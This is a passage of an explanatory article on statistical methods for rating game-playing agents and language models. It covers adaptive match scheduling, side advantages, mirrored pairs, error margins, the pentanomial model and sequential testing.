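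These ratings used no games between trained agents, yet strength grew with network size at almost the same rate, which is good evidence that the original pattern wasn't an artefact of the pool. Neumann and Gros still trusted the first set more, because all the solvers share one strategy, which biases the results. The small agents' ratings were slightly more spread out in the second set, possibly because of that bias.

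Games between the same two agents must also differ from each other to count as separate evidence. Two agents that always choose their best move would play the same game every time. Neumann and Gros added just enough randomness to the agents' moves to keep repeats to about 5% of games or fewer, because more randomness would have narrowed the rating differences.

### An adaptive scheduler in practice

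Game Arena, a platform run by the competition site Kaggle and Google DeepMind, uses an adaptive scheduler to decide which language models play each other. Plomecka and colleagues describe the system. It treats each game separately, and starts by giving every pair of models a fixed allowance of episodes. In most games the allowance is 20 in each seat order, or 40 per pair. Four in a Row and Bargaining have 80 per pair, and poker has 200, with 100 hands in each episode. About every four minutes the scheduler does the following:

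1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all finished episodes of the game.
2. For each pair, divide the estimated gap by its standard error and convert the result into a confidence between 0.5 and 1 that the higher-rated model is really stronger.
3. Keep the full allowance if the confidence is at most 0.95, and reduce it if the confidence is higher.
4. Request the episodes that are still missing from the allowance.

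When the confidence q is above 0.95, the scheduler computes x = (q − 0.95)/0.05 and multiplies the allowance by 1 − x³, rounding down. An allowance of 20 falls to 19 at a confidence of 0.96, 15 at 0.98, 9 at 0.99 and 1 at 0.999. If later results lower the confidence, the allowance rises again. A new model starts with a confidence of 0.5 against every other model. The scheduler also completes any unfinished mirrored pair, in which two models play the same starting condition twice, swapping seats between games.

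The fit uses results against common opponents as well as direct games, so confidence about a pair can be high after a few direct episodes. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other played 95.6% of their allowed episodes, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5%.

By 11 November 2026, the 39 models had played 147,015 episodes of the ten games. Playing every scheduled pair to its full allowance would have taken 384,200 episodes, so the scheduler saved 61.7% of them. The API bill came to $1.44 million instead of $3.81 million. Savings ranged from 50.5% in Bargaining to 72.7% in Four in a Row. Poker accounted for a fifth of the episodes but 72.5% of the cost.

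These percentages depend on the allowances, which Plomecka and colleagues chose for operational reasons, not by calculating how many episodes each game needs. Larger allowances would probably have raised the percentage saved without making the scheduler any better. In the two team games, the scheduler also wrongly counted each episode between two teams of two as four results, which inflated its confidence and made it stop too early. In simulations of the word game, correcting this error cut the share of confident pairs in the wrong order from 1.68% to 0.26%. The scheduler saved 61.9% on the eight two-player games, which don't have this problem.

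### Replaying a complete chess tournament

Checking whether the scheduler was right to skip episodes requires the results of those episodes. Completing all the pairs would have cost another $2.37 million, so Plomecka and colleagues instead tested the scheduler on the records of an earlier chess tournament. It was a full round robin among 18 models, with 40 episodes for each of the 153 pairs, or 6,120 in total. Each time the scheduler requested two episodes for a pair, one in each seat order, it received the next two from the record. They repeated this 200 times, shuffling each pair's recorded episodes each time.

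On average the scheduler stopped after 1,462 episodes, 23.9% of the tournament. The baseline was a uniform schedule that spread the same number of episodes evenly over all pairs.

| Agreement with the complete tournament | Adaptive scheduler | Uniform schedule |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs in the same order | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| The six pairs within 40 points in the same order | 75.2% | 61.1% |
| Same top five models | 100% of runs | 54.5% of runs |
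| Tournament's runner-up placed first | 77.5% of runs | 47.0% of runs |
| Typical rating error | 36.2 points | 34.1 points |

The scheduler roughly halved the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order and always produced the same top five. The uniform schedule needed 60% of the tournament to rank the models equally well. The improvement came from closely rated pairs, since pairs more than 400 Elo points apart stopped after an average of 2.4 episodes and were never ranked in the wrong order.

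The ratings were no more accurate. This makes sense because the scheduler stops once it is clear which of two models is stronger, and measuring the gap exactly would take many more episodes.

The scheduler was also no better at finding the winner. In the complete tournament, the top two models were only 6.7 Elo points apart (95% interval −62 to +67), so even 6,120 episodes didn't settle which was stronger. Yet the scheduler ranked the runner-up first in more than three quarters of the runs. Chance alone should give a rate closer to the uniform schedule's 47%, so the uneven allocation of episodes probably favoured that model.

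The replay covers one game, and the complete tournament is a limited sample. Both schedules also drew their episodes from the reference tournament, so they agree with it more closely than they would with a new one.

Plomecka and colleagues also simulated tournaments in which they knew the true strengths. The scheduler needed 61.6% fewer episodes than a full round robin with 10 models and 76.3% fewer with 50, because a larger pool has more common opponents. With 50 models, it ordered 97.7% of pairs correctly after 11,625 episodes. A full round robin ordered 98.6% correctly but took 49,000 episodes, about four times as many. The simulated results came from a Bradley–Terry model, the same kind the scheduler uses to decide when to stop, so they can't show how well the scheduler works when that model is wrong.

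### Comparing ways to choose the next game

Active evaluation means choosing the next comparison based on earlier results. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 algorithms for it. At each step, an algorithm picks a task and two agents, receives their scores, and updates its ranking. The agents don't play each other, but most of the algorithms treat the higher score as a win. The error, averaged over 10,000 steps, runs from 0 to 1 and combines missing top agents with agents in the wrong order.

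In one simulation with eight agents and 50 fairly similar tasks, averaging each agent's scores had an error of 0.003 for the top three agents, compared with 0.009 for a batch fit of Elo ratings. When Lanctot and colleagues simulated scores from published results of eight agents on 57 Atari games, averaging did worst, with an error of 0.242, while Elo had an error of 0.033. They conclude that Elo is a consistently reliable choice.

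Soft Condorcet Optimization did best on Atari, with an error of 0.019. It adjusts the ratings to reduce a smoothed count of the comparisons that contradict them. It may have had an advantage, because the Atari reference ranking was the one that disagreed least with the 57 individual rankings, and the method pursues nearly the same goal.

Twelve of the 17 algorithms, including Elo and Soft Condorcet Optimization, picked pairs of agents uniformly at random. The other five favoured agents that were doing well, and three of them finished among the last four on Atari. This is only weak evidence against adaptive pairing, because one of the three relied on averages that also failed without it, and another also chose tasks that made the agents look bad. Unlike the Game Arena scheduler, none of the algorithms concentrated on the pairs whose order was most uncertain. Lanctot and colleagues leave this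 to future work.

### When the schedule changes the ratings

If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, an uneven schedule distorts the ratings in a way that more games can't fix. The model assumes the pool is additive, meaning that the log-odds of A beating C equal those of A beating B plus those of B beating C. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* that whenever additivity fails, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. Their proof uses schedules with just enough pairings to connect the pool, so there is only one path between any two policies, and their rating gap is the sum of the gaps implied by the pairings along it.

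The three-policy example from the earlier sections, with exact win rates of 55% for A against B, 55% for A against C, and 95% for B against C, shows how large the difference can be:

| Pairings played | Resulting ratings |
|---|---|
| A–B and A–C | A leads B and C by 35 points each |
| A–B and B–C | A leads B by 35 points, B leads C by 512 |
| A–C and B–C | B leads A by 477 points, A leads C by 35 |
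| All three equally often | B leads A by 77 points, A leads C by 155 |

The policies are the same in every row, and every row assumes unlimited games. A beats B and C, and B beats C, so the pool contains no cycle.

The Game Arena study found a milder version of the same effect. Plomecka and colleagues removed each of the 39 models in turn and simulated the scheduler adding it back, with random results drawn from the models' ratings in each game. The top three models ended 61 to 71 points below their original overall ratings. Replacing the random results with their expected values changed no model's final rating by more than 2.5 points, so chance does not explain the drop.

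The schedule caused this. A model's strength varies from game to game, so its overall rating is a compromise that depends on how many episodes it plays against opponents of similar and very different strength. The simulated scheduler stopped almost all of the most lopsided match-ups after two episodes, while the live one had played about seven on average. A strong model therefore played a larger share of close games, which pulled its rating towards the middle. The original ratings aren't a neutral standard, because they also come from an uneven schedule.

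An evaluator can correct for this by weighting every pair equally in the fit, however many episodes it played. In Game Arena this reversed the order of 22 of the 741 pairs, and no model moved more than four places. But a pair with two episodes then counts as much as one with 40, so the correction brings back some of the noise that the scheduler had avoided.

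## Playing both sides

After scheduling the matchups, the evaluator has to decide which policy plays which side. A side is the role a policy gets in a game, such as first mover, colour or seat, and in many games one side is easier to win from. If policy A always gets the easier side, its win rate reflects both its skill and the advantage of the side. Playing more games makes the win rate estimate more precise but doesn't separate the two effects.

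### Where the advantage comes from

One side's advantage most commonly comes from moving first. Plomecka and colleagues list the effect for each of the ten games in Game Arena. In Four in a Row, the first player can force a win on the standard board. In Dark Hex, where two players try to connect opposite edges of a board without seeing each other's stones, the first mover won 61.6% (±2 percentage points) of 2,424 games. Chess slightly favours White, and Bargaining slightly favours whoever makes the first proposal. In Dots and Boxes, the board size affects who has the advantage. Checkers favours neither side, since perfect play ends in a draw.

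Exploding Kittens has a larger first-mover advantage than its rules might suggest. In the 50-agent tournament, Ananda Kumar found that the first mover won 63.4% of the 612,500 games, a sample large enough that chance error is negligible.

*Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) estimates the effect of colour in chess from 24,888 games at the US Open between 2006 and 2019. When both players are rated 1500, White wins 54.5% of the games that aren't drawn.

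The Elo formula converts these percentages into the rating lead that would have the same effect between equal players:

| Game | Better side | How often it wins | Equivalent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, both players rated 1500 | White | 54.5% of decisive games | 32 points |
| Dark Hex | first player | 61.6% | 82 points |
| Exploding Kittens | first player | 63.4% | 95 points |
| Four in a Row, perfect play | first player | 100% | infinite |

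A Dark Hex player rated 82 Elo points below its opponent would therefore win half its games if it always moved first. The true first-move advantage is probably larger, because the games included mismatches, which the stronger player tends to win whether or not it moves first.

Other asymmetries come from the starting condition. A poker player may get better cards, and the player on the button has the advantage of acting last once the first three shared cards appear. In Word Association, the team that starts has nine words to find and the other team has eight. In a debate, a debater's side includes both the answer it must defend and its turn to speak.

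Some games have many unequal sides. In the board game Terra Mystica, each player picks one of 14 factions with different powers and costs, or one of 20 with the first expansion. *rating system for asymmetric multiplayer games* (2015), by the operator of a site for playing the game online, describes testing a new map. Swapping a couple of hexes to weaken one faction could leave that faction unaffected and make another almost unplayable. The size of a side's advantage therefore depends on the map as well as the game.

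### Random sides and switched sides

Suppose policy A is 100 Elo points stronger than policy B, and the better side is worth 200 points to whoever plays it. On the better side, A is effectively 300 points ahead and has an expected score of 85%. On the worse side, it is effectively 100 points behind and has an expected score of 36%. These average 60.4%.

Tossing a coin for sides before each game removes the bias on average, because each policy has the same chance of getting the better side. A match can still have an uneven split. In 20 games, A has about a one in four chance of getting the better side at least 13 times or at most 7 times. A's expected win rate is 68% with 13 games from the better side and 53% with 7. The typical error from the uneven split is 5.5 percentage points after 20 games and half a point after 2,000.

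Alternating sides gives each agent in a pair exactly half of their games in each seat. Ananda Kumar did this for every pair. Alternation alone doesn't balance the cards, maps or openings, so one agent could still get the strong hands in both seats.

Side-switching also balances differences in starting conditions, because the two games of a mirrored pair start the same way with the sides swapped. In Game Arena, both games use the same random seed, the number from which the program generates the shuffle or the starting position. In poker, the players get each other's hands in the second game. Tiwary and colleagues start their robots at random positions and headings and play two matches per seed, one from each side. Three seeds give six matches per pair of robots, and the eleven seeds of the final round give 22. If a robot starts one match facing away from its opponent, the opponent starts the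 other match facing away from it.

If A and B are equally strong, each mirrored pair has an expected score of 1–1, however much the starting condition favors one side. With random sides, this holds only for the average over many games. Mirrored pairs usually reduce noise too, as mmt (2020) found for chess engines in *Repeating games with switched colors reduces Elo error*.

Using the same seed for both games guarantees only that they start the same way. If random events such as a reshuffle happen later, the two games can diverge as soon as the policies choose different moves. The luck of those events doesn't cancel within the pair, but it favours neither policy on average.

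### Averaging shrinks the gap

In the example, A's average win rate of 60.4% corresponds to a lead of 74 points, although A is 100 points stronger. The size of the shrinkage depends on how much the side matters. The table keeps the true lead at 100 points and varies the side advantage:

| Side advantage | Win rate from the better side | Win rate from the worse side | Average | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
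| 0 | 64.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 100 |
| 100 | 76.0% | 50.0% | 63.0% | 92 |
| 200 | 84.9% | 36.0% | 60.4% | 74 |
| 400 | 94.7% | 15.1% | 54.9% | 34 |
| 800 | 99.4% | 1.7% | 50.6% | 4 |

When win rates are averaged over both sides, the 32-point side advantage measured in chess shrinks a 100-point Elo lead to 99 points. The 95-point side advantage in Exploding Kittens shrinks it to 93.

The order of the two policies survives. Let E(x) be the expected score for a lead of x points, d the true lead and S the side advantage. The average win rate is ½[E(d + S) + E(d − S)]. Since E(d − S) = 1 − E(S − d), this equals

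½ + ½[E(S + d) − E(S − d)]

which is above one half whenever d is positive. The stronger policy therefore always comes out ahead with enough games, provided the side is worth the same to both policies.

The shrinkage also slightly distorts ratings in larger pools. Suppose A is 100 points above B, B is 100 above C, and the side advantage is 400. When win rates are averaged over both sides, A appears 34 points above B and B appears 34 above C, but A appears 74 above C, not the 68 that the two gaps add up to. This happens even though the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly for the games on each side.

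If the side decides every game, each policy wins once per mirrored pair, so both average 50% however large the skill gap. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) gives a formula with the same limit, in which a large enough side effect makes the favoured player certain to win regardless of ability. Two perfect Four in a Row players would split every pair, and so would a perfect player and one that knows only how to win when moving first.

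### Making the game itself fairer

Some games reduce the advantage of moving first with the pie rule. One player makes the first move, and the other then chooses which side to take. This discourages an overwhelming first move, because the opponent would take that side.

Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015), in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, give an invented example with two possible first moves for Black. These are the stronger player's win rates:

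| First move | Playing Black | Playing White |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Move 2 | 100% | 0.01% |

Without the pie rule, the stronger player wins every game as Black. When it plays White, the opponent opens with move 2 and the stronger player almost always loses, so its average win rate is 50.005%. With the pie rule, the stronger player opens with move 1 when it goes first, the opponent takes Black, and the game is even. When the opponent goes first, the stronger player takes Black and wins regardless of the opening. Its average win rate rises to 75%, and its apparent lead rises from almost zero to 191 Elo points.

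The pie rule doesn't always help separate players by strength. In another invented game, it lowers the stronger player's win rate from 95% to 90%. With only two players, the rule provably never separates them more than a referee who knew all the win rates could by imposing the best fixed first move.

Cauwet and colleagues tested the pie rule on programs that differed only in how many simulated games they ran before each move. In the connection game Y on their larger board, the rating gaps between neighbouring programs added up to 947 points when the first player chose the opening, 1,128 with the best fixed opening, and 1,186 with the pie rule. Each setting had 20,000 games, so chance doesn't explain the 239-point difference between the pie rule and letting the first player choose.

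In NoGo, a relative of Go that forbids captures, the corresponding totals on a 6 × 6 board were 263, 277 and 358. Each setting had only 500 games, so each total has a chance error of roughly 40 points, and the 14-point gain from the pie rule could easily be noise. The total for the best fixed opening is also biased upward because that opening was picked as the best of six noisy results.

Both sets of numbers were calculated as if players chose openings perfectly, using the measured win rates. When the NoGo programs chose their own openings on the 5 × 5 board, the total was 240 points instead of 186. Choosing good openings was therefore part of the difference in skill between the programs, and an evaluation that imposes the openings doesn't measure it.

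### Adding a side term to the ratings

An evaluator can also keep the game as it is and estimate the side advantage together with the ratings. Davidson and Beaver proposed this extension of the Bradley–Terry model in 1977. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, write it as a factor that multiplies the strength of the team playing at home. On the Elo scale the factor becomes a number of points, S, added to the rating of the policy on the better side:

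E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R<sub>b</sub> − R<sub>a</sub> − S)/400))

Here A has the better side. If B has it, S is added to R<sub>b</sub> instead. The fitted ratings still make each policy's expected total score equal its actual total score. One more equation determines S by requiring the total points scored from the better side, over all games, to equal the expected number.

Suppose A wins 85 of 100 games from the better side and 36 of 100 from the worse side. These win rates correspond to leads of 301 and −100 points. The true lead is their average, about 101 points, and S is half their difference, about 201. An ordinary fit to the same 200 games, with 121 wins for A, would give a lead of 74 points.

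If every policy plays every other equally often from both sides, the side term doesn't change the ranking. Butler and Whelan show that a fit with the term still ranks the teams by win rate, as in an ordinary round robin. The term changes only the distances between ratings and the predictions for each side. For a leaderboard meant to show which policies win more over both sides, switching sides and fitting ordinary ratings is simpler and makes no assumption about how the advantage works.

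A side term is more useful when a large side advantage would otherwise squeeze the ratings together, when you need to predict games from a known side, or when the recorded games weren't balanced by side and can't be replayed with the sides switched.

Terra Mystica records are unbalanced because players choose their own factions. Some players argued that a faction's win rate meant nothing because good players might prefer that faction, and others argued that a player's win rate meant nothing because the player might prefer good factions. The site's rating system therefore rates factions as well as players. To compare two players, it adds each player's rating to their faction's rating, uses the difference between the two sums in the Elo formula, and then adjusts all four ratings. For example, a player rated 1050 with a faction rated 20 is level with a player rated 1000 with a faction rated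 70, since both sums are 1070.

This works only if players vary their factions. If one player always used the same faction and nobody else used it, the results would determine the sum of the player's and faction's ratings but not how much each contributes.

The single side term also assumes that a side gives every player the same advantage. Glickman tested this assumption in chess with a model in which White's advantage can grow with the players' average strength. The estimated share of decisive games that White wins rose from 54.5% between players rated 1500 to 55.4% between players rated about 1850. The 95% interval for the growth starts at zero, so the evidence is weak. The full model scored best on a standard measure of fit, but a model with no colour effect scored better than one with a constant effect, which is odd because White's advantage is so clear. In chess, a constant term seems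 good enough for most purposes.

A side term also needs enough data. Butler and Whelan give an example with five games among four teams, in which the home team won four times. Teams a and b each won their home game against the other. Without a side term, the fit gives each a 50% chance against the other. With one, it predicts that whichever of the two is at home is certain to win. The fit then reproduces all five results with probability 1, even though it provides almost no information about the teams.

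### Separate ratings for each side

*Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games* (Wise, 2021) considers strategy games in which the two sides have different forces, terrain and criteria for success, all of which can change from one scenario to the next. Wise therefore distinguishes a contest, which is one game as played, from a comparison, which is the fair test that the Bradley–Terry model requires. Wise treats a chess game as both, but in an asymmetric game the evaluator may have to rearrange the results of several contests to get one comparison. For instance, if A and B each attack once and defend once in the same scenario, the evaluator can compare how they did in the same role.

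Butler and Whelan describe a model that gives each team separate home and away strengths. In the same way, each policy becomes two entries in the pool, such as A-attacking and A-defending, and the formula compares the attacker's attacking strength with the defender's defending strength. A policy can then rank first in one role and tenth in the other.

Rating each policy separately on each side nearly doubles the number of estimates. A pool of 39 policies needs 77 independent numbers, compared with 39 when all policies share one side term. The pool is also harder to connect. With only two policies, A-attacking meets only B-defending, and B-attacking meets only A-defending. No path of games links these two match-ups, so we can't tell from the results whether A attacks better than B. A third policy that plays A and B from both sides connects the two match-ups.

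Separate ratings are therefore worthwhile if the evaluator has many games per side and cares about performance in each role. If the side advantage is the same for every policy, a single advantage term gives more precise estimates from the same games.

### What switching sides can't repair

Averaging over sides hides when a policy is good at only one of them. Suppose X beats Y in 95% of games when X moves first and 25% when X moves second, while Z beats Y in 60% of games from either side. Both average 60%, but Z is far better for a task where the policy always moves second. Only a win-rate matrix split by side would show this difference.

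In such a matrix, the entry in row i, column j is policy i's win rate when it moves first against policy j. Entries (i, j) and (j, i) no longer have to sum to 1, and the diagonal shows how much each policy gains from moving first against itself.

Switching sides in the evaluation also doesn't correct for training from only one side. In Exploding Kittens, the learner always moved first during training, so it played half of its tournament games from a seat it had never trained in. The tournament was fair because all the agents had the same handicap, but the 63.4% first-mover win rate may partly reflect training in the first seat as well as an advantage built into the rules. Separating the two effects would require agents trained from both seats.

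Training in only one seat also distorts the training curves. Because of the first-mover advantage, Ananda Kumar expects a learner playing an exact copy of itself to average a reward of about 0.27, not zero. The run that produced the tournament champion ended training at an average reward of 0.32, equivalent to the 66.0% win rate mentioned earlier, so nearly all of its apparent advantage over its opponents could come from moving first.

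Choosing starting positions is harder. Chess-engine testers usually make both engines play from a list of openings, partly to avoid repeating the same game, and play each opening with both colours. If an opening is lost for one side, each engine wins once and the pair ends 1–1. In the discussion after mmt's post, one tester was satisfied that the bad opening cancelled out. Another objected that it still distorted the result, because a strong engine might draw from a forced opening against a weak engine it would easily have beaten from a better line. He preferred to let each engine choose its own openings. A third replied that an engine should be tested on a wide range of positions, including ones it would avoid.

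The objection is right that openings lost for one side shrink the measured rating gap. Suppose one engine scores 64% from ordinary openings, a lead of 100 points, but 30% of the openings on the list are lost for one side. If the engines split the paired games from those openings, its overall score falls to 59.8%, a lead of 69 points. Evaluators can remove the lost openings from the list and still switch colours. Whether the engines should choose their own openings depends on whether the rating is meant to include that choice.

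Very balanced openings can also hide differences in strength, because strong players often draw them. Glickman found in 19,453 master games that draws became more common as the average rating of the two players rose. Because a draw counts as half a win, many draws keep the rating lead small even if one engine wins most of the decisive games, as in the earlier example of 15 wins, 4 losses and 81 draws.

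## How many games are enough

Switching sides removes one source of luck from a match. The remaining luck depends mainly on the number of games and is greater than most people expect.

### The error of a win rate

Every pair of policies has a true win rate p, the one it would settle at after unlimited games. If w is the chance of a win and d the chance of a draw, the variance of a single game's score is w + d/4 − p². Without draws this simplifies to p(1 − p), or 0.25 for two equal policies. When the games are independent, averaging n of them divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the measured win rate is

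√(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of measured win rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true win rate. For win rates near 50%, that margin is 0.98/√n after n games, or 9.8 percentage points after 100 games.

The margin in Elo points is the win-rate margin multiplied by the slope of the formula that converts a win rate p into a rating lead, which is 173.7/(p(1 − p)). At a 50% win rate the slope is 695, so one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 Elo points. The 95% margin of a rating lead near zero is therefore 0.98 × 695/√n, or about 681/√n.

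| Games | Margin of the win rate | Margin of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | ±152 Elo |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±68 Elo |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | ±34 Elo |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±21.5 Elo |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | ±6.8 Elo |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many games. Draws shrink the margin a little, because a half-point is never far from the average score. Between equal policies, the variance of a single game's score is (1 − d)/4, where d is the fraction of games drawn. If half the games are drawn, the margin after 100 games is 48 Elo points instead of 68.

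A match is too short if its margin of error only equals the expected lead. An evaluator who expects a 20-point lead might plan 1,160 games, which gives a margin of 20 points. If the true lead is 20 points, the measured lead will be smaller than that about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. An 80% chance of excluding zero requires about 2,400 games.

### Reading a short match

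Suppose one policy beats another 13–7. Its 65% win rate corresponds to a lead of 108 Elo points. Two equally strong policies would produce a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, in 26% of 20-game matches.

The simple margin is unreliable for so few games, because it calculates the standard error from the measured win rate, which may be far off. After a 20–0 result the formula even gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true win rate p for which the measured rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated at p itself. Solving that condition for p gives, with m for the measured win rate and z = 1.96,

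(m + z²/2n ± z√(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 13–7 result, the interval for the win rate runs from 43% to 82%, so the winner's true lead could be anywhere from −47 to +262 Elo points. The result doesn't establish that the winner is the stronger policy.

For 20–0 the interval runs from 84% to 100%, which means a lead of at least 287 points with no upper limit. The two repairs for perfect records described earlier put the lead at about 460 and 645 points, and both are compatible with the evidence. Only the lower limit comes from the games. (The formula assumes there are no draws. With draws it gives an interval somewhat wider than necessary.)

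Published ratings often rest on samples not much larger than this. In *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) rated a debating system made of four cooperating language-model agents. The ratings came from 200 debates among seven versions of the system, two baselines and ten experienced human debaters. If the humans count as one entry, each entry took part in 40 debates on average. That gives each rating a margin of about ±108 points and the gap between two ratings a margin of about ±150, although tied debates would narrow both. The system may perform comparably to humans, as they conclude, but with these margins a system that wins 70% of its debates against humans could also look comparable.

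### What counts as one observation

In the formulas above, n is the number of independent games, which can be much smaller than the number played. If two policies always choose their best move and one wins 100 repeats of the same game, the Wilson interval for 100–0 puts its true win rate above 96%. But the repeats count as only one independent game, and the interval for 1–0 starts at 21%.

Chess engines can behave this way when each move gets a fixed number of search steps instead of a time limit. The tester Kai Laskos described identical copies of the engine Stockfish playing under such a limit in the discussion following *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* (Michel, 2019). The two games of each mirrored pair were perfectly correlated, so the variance of the pair's total was zero and playing thousands of these games would add no information.

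The solution is to give each pair of games a new random seed or, in chess, a new opening from a large collection, called a book. Randomness in the policies' own moves, as in the Connect Four tests by Neumann and Gros, also works.

Judging a game several times makes its result more reliable but doesn't add observations. Zhang and colleagues had an automatic judge evaluate every debate three times and three human judges vote on it, but each debate still counts as one observation. They also used 66 motions for 200 debates, so some debates share a motion that may favor one entrant. When many games share a starting point, such as a motion, it is safest to treat all games from that starting point as one group.

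The games should also be played under the same conditions. Fishtest, the network of volunteers' computers that tests proposed changes to Stockfish, assumes that the chances of each result are the same on every machine. According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, it uses a chi-squared test to compare each machine's results with the average and find machines that deviate by more than chance would explain.

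### Counting pairs instead of games

The two games of a mirrored pair share a starting condition, so they aren't independent. If the opening favours White, a policy is more likely to win its game as White and lose its game as Black. The two scores are then negatively correlated. With a variance of σ² per game and a correlation of ρ, the average over n games has the variance

σ²(1 + ρ)/n

A negative correlation between the two results in a pair makes the estimate more precise than the same number of independent games would. The correlation can also be positive. If two debaters swap sides on a motion that only one of them knows anything about, that debater is likely to win both debates. Counting those as two independent observations would make the interval too narrow.

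Evaluators don't need to know the sign of the correlation if they take the pair as the unit. A policy can score 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points in a pair. Fishtest records how often each of the five totals occurs and calculates the variance from those counts. Testers call this the pentanomial model, as opposed to the trinomial model of wins, draws and losses. The engine-testing guide *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives an example with 4,186 games, in which the new version won 1,197, lost 1,030 and drew 1,959. The 2,093 pairs split like this:

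| Points from the pair | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1½ | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 130 | 455 | 782 | 570 | 156 |

The new version scored 52.0%, a lead of 13.9 Elo points. The margin of error is ±7.7 points calculated from individual games and only slightly smaller, ±7.6, calculated from pairs, because pairing lowered the variance by only 3%.

In the Stockfish tests, the two games in a pair are far from independent. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) reports a test of a May 2026 change to the engine's parameters, with 20,207 wins, 19,894 losses and 38,071 draws in 78,172 games. If the games had been independent, the new version would have won both games in about 2,600 of the 39,086 pairs and lost both in about 2,500. It won both in seven pairs and lost both in two. Nearly two thirds of the pairs ended 1–1, presumably because the openings favoured one side so much that each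 version won from the better side or neither did.

The variance calculated from the Fishtest game pairs is 35% of the variance calculated from the individual games. The lead was 1.4 Elo points, with a margin of ±1.7 when calculated from games and ±1.0 when calculated from pairs, so it looks like a small improvement rather than a tie only when calculated from pairs. Fishtest would have needed almost three times as many independent games to match that precision.

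The effect was weaker in 2019, when the openings were closer to even. Michel found a correlation of about −0.15, and Laskos measured reductions in variance of 9% to 17%. Laskos found the same 12% reduction between successive versions of Stockfish and between distant ones. This counts against another possible explanation for the effect, that successive versions play similar games from the same position because they resemble each other.

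Michel also calculated that a correlation of −0.15 with 64% draws requires one side's advantage to vary between openings with a standard deviation of about 81 Elo points. Two rough measurements by Laskos gave 53 and 70. These are close enough to 81 that uneven openings are probably the main cause of the correlation.

One participant in a forum exchange objected that statistical tests of engines assume independent games and that colour-reversed games violate this assumption. Grant (2024), in *Self testing vs Gauntlets*, replied that this may be a problem for a program that counts single games, but not for Fishtest or OpenBench, a similar testing system, because both count pairs.

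According to its release announcement, Stockfish 17 wins up to 4.5 times more game pairs than it loses against Stockfish 16, and gains up to 46 Elo points. A 46-point gain corresponds to a win rate of under 57%. The pair ratio and the Elo gain can both be correct because the ratio leaves out tied pairs.

### Intervals for a whole leaderboard

There is no simple formula for the error of a rating fitted to hundreds of pairings, so evaluators often use the bootstrap. They draw a new set of results at random from the actual ones, with replacement, so some results appear more than once and others not at all. They then refit the ratings, and repeat the process several hundred times. Each policy's 95% confidence interval spans the middle 95% of its refitted ratings.

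Plomecka and colleagues drew 500 such samples for the 39 language models on the Game Arena leaderboard. They drew separately within each game, each pair of models and each seat order, so every sample had as many games from each seat as the original. Then they varied what counted as one observation:

| One observation is | Average width of a 95% interval | Pairs of models told apart, of 741 |
|---|---|---|
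| one of four results from each team game | 12.65 Elo | 695 |
| one complete game | 13.82 Elo | 691 |
| one complete game, ignoring seat order | 14.60 Elo | 691 |
| one mirrored pair | 13.82 Elo | 693 |

The first row repeats the scheduler's mistake of counting each team game four times. This makes the intervals 8% narrower, as if there were about a fifth more data. Only two of the ten games are team games. If all ten were, the intervals would be half as wide as they should be. Ignoring seat order widens the intervals, because it adds random variation from uneven seat splits, which the real schedule ruled out.

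Treating mirrored pairs as units narrowed the intervals by 12% for Bargaining and 10% for poker, which is equivalent to playing about 28% and 23% more episodes. It makes sense that these two games benefit, because swapping the private valuations or the hands cancels much of the luck. The average interval on the combined leaderboard didn't shrink, so most of the other games gained little or nothing.

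Readers of a leaderboard usually compare two models by checking whether their intervals overlap, which is too strict a test. If two independent ratings each have a margin of ±7, the margin of their difference is 7 × √2, or about ±10, so a 12-point gap exceeds its margin even though the intervals overlap. Even by the correct test, neighbours on the Game Arena leaderboard are hard to separate. With complete games as the unit, 691 of the 741 pairs had a clear order, but only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbours did.

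The bootstrap fails on perfect records. Every resample of a 20–0 result is also 20–0, so the bootstrap estimates zero uncertainty when the real uncertainty is large. It also measures only chance variation, so it can't detect bias from an uneven schedule.

### Why stopping early misleads

The margins so far assume that the evaluator fixed the number of games in advance. In practice, an evaluator may be tempted to watch the results and stop when they look convincing.

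If an evaluator compares two equal policies and stops as soon as the 95% interval excludes an even match, each additional check raises the chance of a false alarm. A single check has a 5% chance. Checking every 100 games raises it to about 19% over 1,000 games and about 37% over 10,000, and with no limit on the number of games, a false alarm is eventually certain. This happens because each interval is correct for its own check alone, but the evaluator reports the check whose interval excluded an even match.

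Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* calls conclusions from an unfinished test meaningless. It also recommends trying an idea at most four or five times, because one attempt will eventually pass by luck. If a worthless change has a 5% chance of passing each test, five attempts give it a 23% chance of passing at least once.

### Tests that decide when to stop

A sequential test lets the evaluator check the results after every game, because its stopping rule accounts for repeated checks. The usual choice is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which compares two hypotheses about the new policy, for example H0, that its true win rate is 50%, and H1, that it is 55%. After each game the evaluator updates the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), the logarithm of the results' probability under H1 divided by their probability under H0.

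Without draws, a win adds ln(0.55/0.50) = 0.095 to the LLR and a loss adds ln(0.45/0.50) = −0.105. After the 13–7 match the LLR is 0.50, so the result is only 1.65 times as probable under H1 as under H0. If each kind of error may occur 5% of the time, the test continues until the LLR reaches +2.94, which means accepting H1, or −2.94, which means accepting H0.

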